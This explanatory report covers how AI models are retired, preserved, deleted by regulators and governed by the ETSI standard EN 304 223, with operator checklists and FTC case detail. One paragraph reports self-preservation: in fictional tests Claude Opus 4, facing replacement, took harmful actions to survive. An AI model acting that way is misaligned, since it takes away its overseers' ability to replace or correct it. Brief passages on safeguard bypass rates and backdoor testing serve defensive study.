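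Hospitals can also come to depend on a model. The four health systems relied on the alerts for patient care, so they could not test both versions silently before switching. Before a hospital starts using such a model, it should decide who can switch it off and how staff will check for sepsis without it.

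## Claude Opus 3, retired from service but not deleted

On 5 January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a language model it had released in March 2024, but it kept the weights and let some customers keep using the model. Retirement normally ends users' access, so Opus 3 is only partly retired. An operator who sees a model listed as "retired" therefore can't assume that nobody can use it.

### What Anthropic promised and did

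Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) set out the policy two months earlier. The company promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or makes significant use of internally, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promised to write a post-deployment report on each model it deprecates and to store the report with the weights. The report includes Anthropic's analysis and one or more interviews with the model. In the interviews, staff ask the model about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models, though Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences.

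Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were broadly neutral but included requests for a standard interview process and for more help for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for users changing models.

Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It remains available to all paying subscribers on claude.ai, and developers can apply to use it through the API. Its interview answers included a wish to keep sharing "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review and post the essays but don't edit them. Anthropic has not promised the same treatment for other models.

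The post-deployment report could be very useful to a security team if it also listed the model's known faults, the dates of any incidents and the software needed to run the weights. Anthropic mentions none of these in its description of the report.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It lists four drawbacks of retiring a model. Users lose a model they value, and researchers lose one they could study or compare with newer ones. The other two drawbacks concern safety and the model's welfare.

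The safety concern comes from fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. The model mostly argued for its survival by ethical means, but it took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic thinks a less threatening retirement process could make such behaviour less likely. This is plausible, but neither announcement reports testing whether the commitments have had this effect.

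Anthropic calls the welfare concern the most speculative of the four. The company is uncertain whether its models have any moral status and describes the interviews as a precaution. It also warns that an interview's context and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* criticises the whole approach, arguing that talk of a model's preferences encourages vulnerable people to believe chatbots are conscious. The security case for keeping weights doesn't depend on who is right.

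### From notice to the last request

The retirement of a hosted model usually has four steps:

1. The provider gives notice, sets a final date and recommends a replacement.
2. The deprecated model still answers requests, but some providers turn away new customers.
3. On the final date, the provider stops running the model for ordinary customers.
4. Later requests under the old name either fail or go to a different model.

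The length of each step depends on the provider. The table compares Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as of early December 2026, with the policies of OpenAI and two cloud companies, Microsoft (as of May 2026) and Amazon. Amazon's terms, set out in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, apply to models launched since 7 September 2026.

| Provider | Minimum notice | After the final date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail with a 404 (not found) error |
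| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 months for specialised versions, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | The standard API refuses requests |
| Microsoft | Final date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Requests fail with a 410 (gone) error, unless Microsoft has moved the customer to a newer model |
| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail |

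Anthropic announced the retirement of Opus 3 on 30 June 2025, giving developers 189 days' notice. For every model it has retired since April 2026, it has given between 60 and 62 days. Developers using Claude Opus 4.5 will get 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027, a period that includes the year-end holidays.

OpenAI told developers on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o would leave its API on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although the model appears to belong in the group that gets six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI doesn't cite either reason in its schedule. Operators would be wise to keep a tested replacement ready so that they don't depend on the full notice period.

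A model's retirement date also depends on where a customer buys access. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from its standard service on 31 March 2026, more than nine months before it is due to leave OpenAI's own API. Anthropic emails customers who use a deprecated model through its API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

The word "deprecated" has no consistent meaning, even within Microsoft. In the company's documentation, a deprecated model still works for existing customers. But its API labels a model "Deprecated" once it has shut down and "Deprecating" while it still works. A monitoring script that followed the documentation would list a model as available after it had shut down.

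Providers revise old notices. Anthropic's list now recommends Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Opus 3, although Opus 4.8 did not exist when Opus 3 retired. An operator that may later have to explain why it chose a particular replacement should save a dated copy of the original notice.

### Redirected requests are unreviewed updates

In May 2025 developers noticed that Google had redirected the dated model name "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" to the 6 May version without announcing it, according to *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One developer wrote that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes, and that the application had stopped working properly. The team behind Aider, a coding benchmark, had found a mistake in its published costs for the March version but could no longer run that version to correct them.

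Google's documentation warned that preview models could change without notice, and some developers on the thread thought this was enough. It was fair warning that the March version might disappear, but a date in a model's name is useful only if the name always refers to the same version. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirmed that Google later redirected the 6 May version too.

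A silent redirect changes the model version without giving the operator a chance to review the change. If the provider of the insurer's fraud-scoring model redirected the insurer's requests to another model, the insurer would apply its threshold of 70 to scores from a model it had not tested or approved. The log would still show the old name, so any shift in the scores would look like drift.

One developer on the Google thread would have preferred the model to go offline rather than spend hours debugging the changed behaviour.

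Operators can sometimes catch a redirect automatically by having a program compare the model name it requested with the name in each response and raise an alarm if they differ. Another developer posted a response that showed such a mismatch. The request was for the March version, but the response's version field named the May version. The check works only if the provider fills in that field honestly.

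Announced upgrades are better, but the operator still has to test the new model. Microsoft lets customers on its standard service choose between three settings:

| Setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| Upgrade at the next default version | The model changes whenever Microsoft sets a new default |
| Upgrade at expiry | The model changes only when the old version retires |
| No automatic upgrade | The service stops when the old version retires |

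The last setting works like a strict pin, so it suits an operator that has already planned the move. AWS never moves its customers to a new model automatically, so it doesn't offer them this choice.

Testing a replacement model in advance can be difficult. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved customers on regional deployments, which run in a single region, to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available as a standard regional deployment until that day. A customer whose data had to stay in one region might have had to test the new model with invented data on Microsoft's global service.

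### GPT-4o's two withdrawals from ChatGPT

Consumer chatbot users have no such settings. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had missed. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Fifteen days' notice seems short after Altman's promise, although users had some warning from the first withdrawal that the model would not last.

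More than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. Some described it as a friend or a lifesaver, while doctors linked it to psychotic episodes. VentureBeat reported one argument that the campaign was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. OpenAI had already admitted, in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

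The abrupt first withdrawal may therefore have made users less safe. OpenAI had to reverse it, and a model with a known weakness stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI might have retired the model sooner if it had first given users a few months' notice.

Anthropic kept Opus 3 available partly because users were fond of it, while OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o even though some users were attached to it. Both decisions are defensible. Users' attachment is a good reason to give more notice before retiring a model, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe to keep running.

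The withdrawal also changed products that customers had built. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks, moved automatically to newer models. Business customers could keep GPT-4o in theirs until 3 April. After that, an employee who opened one of these custom GPTs got a different model under the same name. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it would keep GPT-4o's weights.

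### The operator's side of a retirement

When a provider shuts down a model, the operator still has old keys, permissions, code and data to deal with. Suppose the insurer's provider gives 60 days' notice on the fraud-scoring model. The insurer's staff could work through these steps:

1. Find every call to the model. Some providers, including Anthropic, let customers export their usage by model and by API key (the secret code that identifies a program to the provider). The insurer's export shows three keys. One is for fraud scoring, one is for a monthly report, and the third belongs to a former contractor's forgotten script. Staff also search their code, settings and bills of materials, because the export may omit requests made through a cloud platform.
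2. Test the replacement. On 1,000 stored claims, the old model scores 100 above the review threshold and the new one scores 80. Only 62 claims are on both lists, so 38 would lose their review and 18 would gain one. Staff read those 56 claims before setting a new threshold, then move the live traffic over in stages.
3. Revoke keys and tool permissions. The contractor's key would still work with the provider's other models, at the insurer's expense. The old system's access to the claims database also remains until somebody removes it.
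4. Remove fallback routes, which are instructions to use the old model if the new one fails. After the final date, such a route would fail just when the insurer needed it.
5. Deal with fine-tuned versions, training files and logs. The insurer keeps the record of which version scored each claim, since a customer may dispute a decision years later, and securely deletes personal data it no longer needs.
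6. Confirm that traffic has stopped. A week before the final date, staff block the old model on the insurer's own network for a day. Any program they missed will fail while they can still restore it. They also check a full month's usage, because a one-day test could miss the monthly report.

The day after the final date, staff should send one more request under the old name and expect an error. An ordinary answer would mean that the provider had redirected the request or was still running the model.

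The replacement may also reject requests that worked before. The shop's version record sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, to 0.2. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error for any temperature other than the default. If the shop moved its assistant to one of these models without changing this line, every request would fail.

A fallback model can become unavailable even before its final date. Once a model on AWS enters its notice period, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. An operator that keeps an old version for emergencies would have to send it occasional test requests.

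Customers probably need to start replacing fine-tuned models earliest. On OpenAI's API, a fine-tuned model stops working when its base model does, so fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will stop on 14 January 2027. OpenAI will also stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform on 6 January, so a customer who waited until the last week could not train a replacement there.

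As of May 2026, Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o running until October 2027, 18 months after it retired the base version from its standard service. This gives customers more time to move, but a weakness in the base model could survive in the copies. A security team that checked only whether the base model had been retired would miss the copies still running.

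An operator that runs its own copy of a model has no provider to shut off access, so when it retires the model it also has to find and remove every copy. If it published the model on a hub, it should keep the account name so a stranger can't claim it.

### Whether old models should stay reachable

Withdrawing an old model removes a target that may be easier to attack than its successors. According to the UK government, the UK AI Security Institute has found that safeguards are improving, although it could bypass those of every system it tested and protection varies between companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a similar trend in prompt injection, where attacks succeeded less often as training methods improved. Sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

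These trends don't show that Opus 3 in particular is easy to attack. Anthropic says it was its most aligned model when it was released, but this mainly describes how it behaves with ordinary users, not how well it resists a determined attacker. An old model is also less capable than a new one, so an attacker who gets past its safeguards usually gains less.

The greater risk comes from the systems an old model can still access. A subscriber who manipulates Opus 3 in a chat window may get text that Anthropic would rather it didn't produce, but someone who manipulates the shop's forgotten version 5 can get customers' addresses, because that version still has access to the order system. Operators should remove an old model's permissions promptly, even if the provider keeps the model running.

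### Reasons to keep the weights

A provider can end all access to a model and still keep its weights for investigations. If a customer claims in 2028 that a model gave dangerous advice in 2025, investigators with the weights can ask it the same question. If researchers discover poisoned documents in a widely used dataset, a developer can test its older models for a backdoor. Engineers can also compare a faulty new model with its predecessors to find when the fault first appeared. This would have helped with a habit that spread between models, such as the goblins in OpenAI's models.

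Preserving old models helps research for similar reasons. Nobody outside Google could correct Aider's cost figures once the March version of Gemini was unavailable. But an archive helps outside researchers only if the provider runs the model for them. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again but has not given a date.

The weights alone may not be enough to reproduce an old answer, because the answer also depends on the rest of the configuration. Anthropic's promise covers the weights and the post-deployment report. An archive intended for investigations should also include the system prompt, safety filters and serving software, along with hashes of all the files.

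### Archived weights as a theft target

A stored model's weights can still be stolen, and the thief can then run the model without the provider's filters, monitoring or account bans. A forgotten archive may also be easier to steal from than a live service, because fewer people would notice an intruder.

RAND recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, using hardware-based encryption for stored weights, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, and limiting access to authorised staff by role. It lists these controls for deployed models and has no separate set for archived ones, but all of them suit an archive.

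European guidance is more explicit about how long protection must last. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) tell companies that sign the code to maintain security measures until a model's weights are publicly downloadable or securely deleted. A retired model therefore needs protection for as long as the company keeps it. The code is for providers of the most advanced models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that it covers insider threats as well as physical and cyber security.

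The code exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. Opus 3 is probably exempt, because it dates from March 2024 and the *International AI Safety Report* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025.

The exemption makes sense for the danger it addresses, since a criminal who wants a capable model without safeguards can download a better one for free. But an old model's weights may contain traces of private training data, and they could help an attacker look for weaknesses that the model's successors share. A company therefore still has good reason to protect an exempt model, and the extra cost is small if it already has a secure archive.

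Storing the weights offline would reduce the risk further, and investigators and researchers can usually wait a day or two for access. Anthropic can't fully do this with Opus 3 while it serves the model to subscribers, so continued access makes theft somewhat more likely, and it also costs money. For most retired models, the best arrangement is probably to end public access, keep one encrypted offline copy and a backup, require two people to approve any use, and log each time somebody opens the archive.

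Anthropic has promised to keep the weights only for as long as the company exists, which leaves open who would control or protect them if it closed. A company making such a promise should name a successor or set terms for deletion while it still has the staff to carry them out.

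## Models deleted by order of the US Federal Trade Commission

In May 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, finalised an order against Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app called Ever. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos, as well as some of the photos. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement means making a wrongdoer give up what it gained, in this case the models.

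### What the orders required

The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users its photo app, Ever, would apply facial recognition only if they turned it on, when it was on automatically for most of them. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC used the same remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app collected health information from children as young as eight. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the case as the first children's privacy case to require the deletion of models. In December 2023, the FTC applied the remedy to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops.

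| Company | What it had to delete | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Everalbum (2021) | Face embeddings (numbers that describe a face) made without users' consent | 90 days |
| Everalbum (2021) | Models and algorithms built with users' images | 90 days |
| WW International (2022) | Children's personal information, unless a parent agreed that the company could keep it | 30 days |
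| WW International (2022) | Models and algorithms built with children's information | 90 days |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Customers' images, and the models and data derived from them | 45 days for the images |

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* for Everalbum covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, a term that includes their photos. Everalbum could keep a face embedding if the user consented to it before the deadline, but the order has no such exception for models.

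Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury, but its order does not specify a deletion method or require an outside inspection. WW International had to make the same sworn statement about its models, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). WW also had to tell the FTC how it had notified parents and how many accounts it had notified, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

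Little public information exists about how Everalbum carried out the deletions. In a 2021 letter to the campaign group World Privacy Forum, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, the FTC agreed to publish the company's compliance report. The company, by then called Paravision, addressed the deletions in one sentence of the report, confirming that it had sent the required statements on time. Paravision added that the technology it sells was not trained on Ever users' data. It did not say whether it had retrained its products or had never used the data in them.

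### Copies held by other companies

Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify third parties that held the images or anything built from them and instruct them to delete this material, according to HIPAA Journal. In the same case, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and had no documents to back them up. If so, Rite Aid may have struggled to identify every supplier that had received the images.

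A more recent deletion came in 2026, twelve years after the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) reports the FTC's allegation that the companies had no agreement on how Clarifai could use the data. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the settlement order bars OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data.

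The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but Clarifai certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company later told a member of Congress it had deleted about three million photos and the models trained on them. After twelve years, Clarifai would have needed very good records to know whether any newer model descended from the deleted ones.

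The FTC seems to have ordered fewer model deletions since 2023. Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* describes settlements that made companies delete children's data, including one with the developers of the game Genshin Impact, but mentions no deleted models in those cases.

### Finding every copy of a model

To comply with an order of this kind, a company first has to work out which models it trained on the data the order covers. Suppose a regulator tells the shop from the earlier examples to delete every model built with customer conversations it had no permission to use. If the shop had recorded the hash of each training dataset in build attestations, it could search them and find alder-orders-2. Without them, it would have to rely on its engineers' memories or delete every model it had trained since it began collecting the conversations.

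The shop then has to find all the copies and descendants of alder-orders-2.

| What to look for | Why a search could miss it | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from training | Each has different weights, so a different hash | Training log with each checkpoint's hash and location |
| Replicas and backups | Automatic systems make them | List of storage locations and backup schedules |
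| Caches | Servers and engineers' laptops keep downloaded files | Download log |
| Partners' copies | They are outside the shop's systems | Contracts and delivery records |
| Quantised and fine-tuned versions | Their weights and names may have changed | Lineage records |
| Distilled models | They share no weights with the original | Record of which model produced the training data |

A manager who has to swear that every copy is gone needs lineage records kept as the models were made, because the shop can't reliably create those records after the order arrives. Ancestry tests might find some unrecorded links, but only among models that the shop already suspects.

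It is also legally unclear whether a deletion order covers distilled models. A fine-tuned copy of alder-orders-2 clearly contains something the shop learned from the conversations, but a distilled model was trained on the answers of alder-orders-2, possibly without using the conversations themselves. The phrase "in whole or in part" could arguably cover it, but the Everalbum order doesn't mention descendants. A regulator that wants distilled models deleted should say so in the order.

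### Clear, purge and destroy

Deleting a file in the ordinary way usually removes only the computer's pointer to it, and the contents stay on the drive until other data replaces them. The standard US guidance on removing data properly comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the second revision in September 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define sanitisation as making data infeasible to access "for a given level of effort". Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the three methods:

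| Method | How it works | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites the storage that users can reach | Casual attempts to recover the data |
| Purge | Uses stronger techniques, such as erasing whole blocks of memory | Laboratory attacks |
| Destroy | Shreds or burns the drive | Any reuse of the drive or recovery of its data |

Many modern drives have spare areas that ordinary software can't reach, so overwriting can leave data behind. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says the revised guidance warns of this risk. Model weights are valuable enough to justify purging or destroying the drive.

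Cryptographic erasure is a form of purging that suits cloud storage, since customers can't shred a cloud provider's drives. The owner encrypts the data before storing it and later destroys the key, which leaves the encrypted files in place but unreadable. This works only if the encryption is strong, nobody stored an unencrypted version earlier, and the owner destroys every copy of the key.

NIST's guidance won't help a company find its models. Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote in the July 2025 draft that they assumed organisations already knew where their information was. They warned that an organisation that doesn't know "will likely lose control of some media containing sensitive data".

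### One key, three regions and a partner's copy

Suppose the shop stores copies of alder-orders-2 in cloud regions in Ireland, Virginia and Singapore, all encrypted with the same key. The model has 30 billion weights of two bytes each, so each copy takes up 60 gigabytes. The shop also gave the model to a courier company, which decrypted it and runs it on its own server to answer questions about deliveries.

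To comply with the order, the shop destroys the key. By deleting 32 bytes, it makes 180 gigabytes of weights unreadable on three continents.

| Copy | After the shop destroys the key |
|---|---|
| Ireland, encrypted | Unreadable |
| Virginia, encrypted | Unreadable |
| Singapore, encrypted | Unreadable |
| Courier's server, decrypted | Still works |

The courier no longer needs the key, so the shop has to get the courier to delete its copy and confirm this in writing. If the contract doesn't require this, the shop may only be able to ask. The shop also has to find out whether the courier has fine-tuned the model or passed it on.

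The shop could overlook copies in its own systems too. A server running the model holds decrypted weights in its memory, so staff have to shut it down. An engineer may have exported a backup of the key. Staff can check the log of the shop's key-management service to see who used the key to decrypt the model and when, including anyone the shop had forgotten about.

Before destroying a key, staff should check what else it protects. If the shop used the same key for its refund records, it would lose those as well. A separate key for each model avoids this.

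### Proving that no copy is left

A company can show that it destroyed a particular drive or key, but not that it found every copy of the model. A sworn statement gives the person who signs it a strong reason to search carefully, but it is only evidence of what that person believes.

Better documentation can reduce this doubt. Blancco, another seller of erasure software, explains that NIST's revised guidance separates verification, which confirms that the erasure finished, from validation, which confirms that the data is gone. A certificate for each drive records the drive's serial number and the erasure method. Regulators could ask for these certificates along with the lineage records and the key log. An outside auditor could then compare the list of deleted copies with storage bills and backup schedules, which might reveal a copy the company missed.

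The Everalbum order already lets the FTC investigate further by demanding more reports, inspecting records and interviewing staff who agree to it. No public document appears to show whether the FTC did any of this.

The company should keep the deleted model's hash, because nobody can rebuild the weights from it and it would identify an exact copy that turned up later. A regulator would need more to recognise a descendant, such as a record, made before deletion, of the model's outputs on a few thousand random prompts. Nikolić and colleagues' ancestry test compares outputs, so investigators could use this record to test a suspicious model after the original weights were gone. Because the test produces false alarms, a match should lead to an investigation, not an immediate penalty.

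### Why machine unlearning is different

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. A company would prefer this to deletion because it could keep the model and avoid the cost of retraining. But unlearning would probably not satisfy an order like the one against Everalbum, since the company would still have developed the model partly with the forbidden data.

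There is also good reason to doubt that unlearning removes the information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models then regained 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which they couldn't have worked out from the ones used in retraining. The information must have remained in the weights in some form.

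Quantisation, a routine way to compress a model by rounding its weights, can also undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding removed much of the change. A company could therefore test an unlearned model, find nothing wrong and then restore the information by compressing the model for release.

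These experiments tested particular methods, and newer ones may do better. Unlearning may still help make a chatbot less likely to repeat someone's address. For a deletion order, the safer course is to retrain from a checkpoint that predates the data, or from scratch if no such checkpoint exists. The company can choose the right checkpoint only if it recorded when it began training on each dataset.

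### When the law also requires records

A company may have to delete a model that a court needs as evidence. If a customer is suing the shop because alder-orders-2 refused a refund, deleting the model could prevent an expert from testing it to find out why.

The Everalbum order sensibly let the company keep material that another legal duty required it to preserve, including evidence for a lawsuit, but the company had to describe the material and name the duty. Once that duty ended, the company had 30 days to swear that it had deleted the material. While such a duty lasts, a company should take the model out of service and keep only an encrypted copy that few people can open. It would have to encrypt this copy with a new key before destroying the old key.

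A provider can usually delete a model and still keep the technical documentation that the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Once the Act's rules for these systems apply, providers will have to keep that documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, and automatic logs for at least six months. The documentation describes the system's design, training data and tests. The ten-year rule doesn't cover the model's weights.

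The two duties conflict if the documents or logs contain data that must be deleted. For example, a test report might include users' photos. The provider could remove the photos and keep the results, as long as the law doesn't require the originals. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft advises US agencies to consult their privacy and records officers before sanitising anything, which is good advice for companies too.

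### Weights that anyone can download

A developer can't recall weights it has released openly. It can remove the model from its own page, but people who downloaded it will keep their copies, and some will have published quantised or fine-tuned versions under other names.

An order wouldn't bind most people who had already downloaded a model. The Everalbum order covers the company, its staff and agents, and others who act together with it and have received notice of the order. A stranger who downloaded a model years earlier would normally not be included. A company can carry out a duty to instruct third parties, as in Rite Aid's case, only if it knows who they are, and download counts don't identify them.

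The developer can still limit further spread by publishing the model's hash with a warning, asking hubs to block that file and its known derivatives, and contacting the users it can identify. These steps would not help much if the model can reproduce private photos or records, so the developer needs to check that it has permission to use the data before it releases the weights.

### Whether the remedy is too harsh

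In a critical analysis of the Everalbum settlement, the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) pointed out that the company had to delete intellectual property as well as data. The loss can be far larger than the company's gain from the data. If a model cost $10 million to train and 100,000 of its training photos lacked consent, deleting it costs the company $100 for each of those photos. If only 1,000 photos lacked consent, the cost rises to $10,000 per photo, although the company wronged fewer people.

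The usual defense of these orders is that a company shouldn't profit from data it had no right to use. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum settlement a "course correction" because earlier settlements had let companies keep what they built. If a company had to delete only the photos, it could train its model first and give up the photos once it no longer needed them.

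The FTC also had few other ways to penalise Everalbum. It told the World Privacy Forum that the law doesn't allow it to seek civil penalties for a first offence of the kind it alleged. Ordering the company to delete its models was therefore the main way to make it lose something of value. This reason for ordering deletion is weaker where a civil penalty is available, as it was against WW International, which paid $1.5 million according to the Department of Justice.

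Some critics say such orders burden innovation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation", as Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

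The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool, whereas Everalbum had broken its own promises. The OkCupid settlement shows that the FTC still acts on broken privacy promises, so it could order another deletion, though it seems less inclined to than in 2021.

The known cases don't show that deletion ruins companies. Paravision was still selling facial recognition a year after its order. But if its products really didn't depend on Ever users' photos, the order may have done it little harm, so we can't infer from its survival how a company would fare if it had to destroy its main product. None of these orders involved a large general-purpose model, which would cost far more to retrain.

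Deletion looks fair when the disputed data was central to the model. When the data was a tiny part of a large training set, a regulator could let the company retrain without it and set a deadline for deleting the old version. Customers may need that time too. For example, a hospital that relied on the model would have to test a replacement before switching, and 90 days might not be enough.

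## What the European standard EN 304 223 requires

The FTC imposed its deletion duties on one company at a time, after something had allegedly gone wrong. A security standard can set similar duties in advance for everyone who builds or runs an AI model. The European standards body ETSI adopted such a standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has 72 provisions under 13 principles and covers a system's life from design to disposal. It is fairly strong on inventories and version control, but only two provisions deal with the end of a model's life.

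### From a UK code to a European standard

The standard builds on guidelines from British and American security agencies and on the British government's Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security, which went through a global consultation in 2024, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI (2025) announced a first version in April 2025 as a technical specification, a less formal type of document. National standards bodies then approved it as a European Standard. The standard's definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", a phrase apparently left over from the British text. The British government plans to update its code to match the standard, techUK reports.

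National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The deadline didn't apply to companies, which can ignore the standard unless a law or contract refers to it. Estonia's edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation as its basis, so conforming to EN 304 223 doesn't appear to give a company any legal presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act. A separate draft standard, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, covers high-risk systems.

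Voluntary standards sometimes become law. Australia based its rules for internet-connected consumer devices, mandatory since 4 March 2026, on an earlier ETSI standard, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026).

### Who has to do what

The standard gives most duties to three roles: developers, system operators and data custodians. Data custodians protect the data's integrity and control who may use it. One organisation can have several roles. The shop from the earlier examples is a developer because it fine-tuned alder-orders-2, an operator because it runs the assistant, and a data custodian because it controls its customers' conversations. Any provision that relies on the custodian as a check is weaker in this case, because the shop would be checking itself.

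In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation can skip a recommendation and still conform. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should". The table lists the provisions that matter most for tracking, versioning and retiring models.

| Provision | Wording | Who | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-1 | Shall | All three roles | Keep an inventory of assets and how they depend on one another |
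| 5.2.1-2 | Shall | All three roles | Track, authenticate, secure and control versions of assets |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Should | Operators | Be able to restore a known good state |
| 5.2.3-3 | Shall | Developers, operators | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| 5.2.3-4 | Shall | Operators | Tell end-users before updating a model |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Shall | Developers | Publish hashes of model components they give to others |
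| 5.2.4-3 | Should | Developers | Log changes to system prompts and other configuration |
| 5.4.1-2 | Should | Developers | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
| 5.4.1-3 | Should | Developers | Help operators respond to changes, for example with versioned APIs |
| 5.4.2-1 | Shall | Operators | Log system and user actions |
| 5.4.2-2 | Should | Operators | Analyse the logs for drift, poisoning and other anomalies |
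| 5.4.2-3 | Should | Developers, operators | Monitor a system's internal states where this helps security |
| 5.4.2-4 | Should | Developers, operators | Monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes |
| 5.5.1-1 | Shall | Developers, operators | Dispose of data and models securely when transferring or sharing ownership |
| 5.5.1-2 | Shall | Developers, operators | Delete "applicable data and configuration details" when decommissioning |

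### Inventories, hashes and evaluations

The inventory provision would require the insurer to list letter-sorter-4, but it doesn't mention lineage. The supplier could leave the parent model, Alder-30B, out of its own inventory by arguing that the finished model no longer depends on it.

TR 104 128, a guide published in May 2025 (ETSI, 2025), gives more detail. It was written for the April specification, which has the same provision numbers as the standard. The guide applies each provision to four imaginary systems: a chatbot app, a fraud detection model, a platform that sells access to language models, and a small organisation's openly released model. For fraud detection, it suggests a register of every model's version, source, training datasets and retraining. It treats a machine-readable bill of materials as optional. Because the insurer has 40 applications to search, it would be better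 off with a machine-readable list, ideally one with the G7 elements.

The standard requires developers to publish hashes so that others can "verify the authenticity of the components", but hashes alone can't prove authenticity. A stranger who took over an abandoned account could publish new hashes along with new files. The standard never explicitly requires a digital signature. It also doesn't tell operators to compare the hashes, though an auditor could reasonably expect them to do so under the general duty to authenticate assets. The provision doesn't help customers of a hosted model, because they receive no files.

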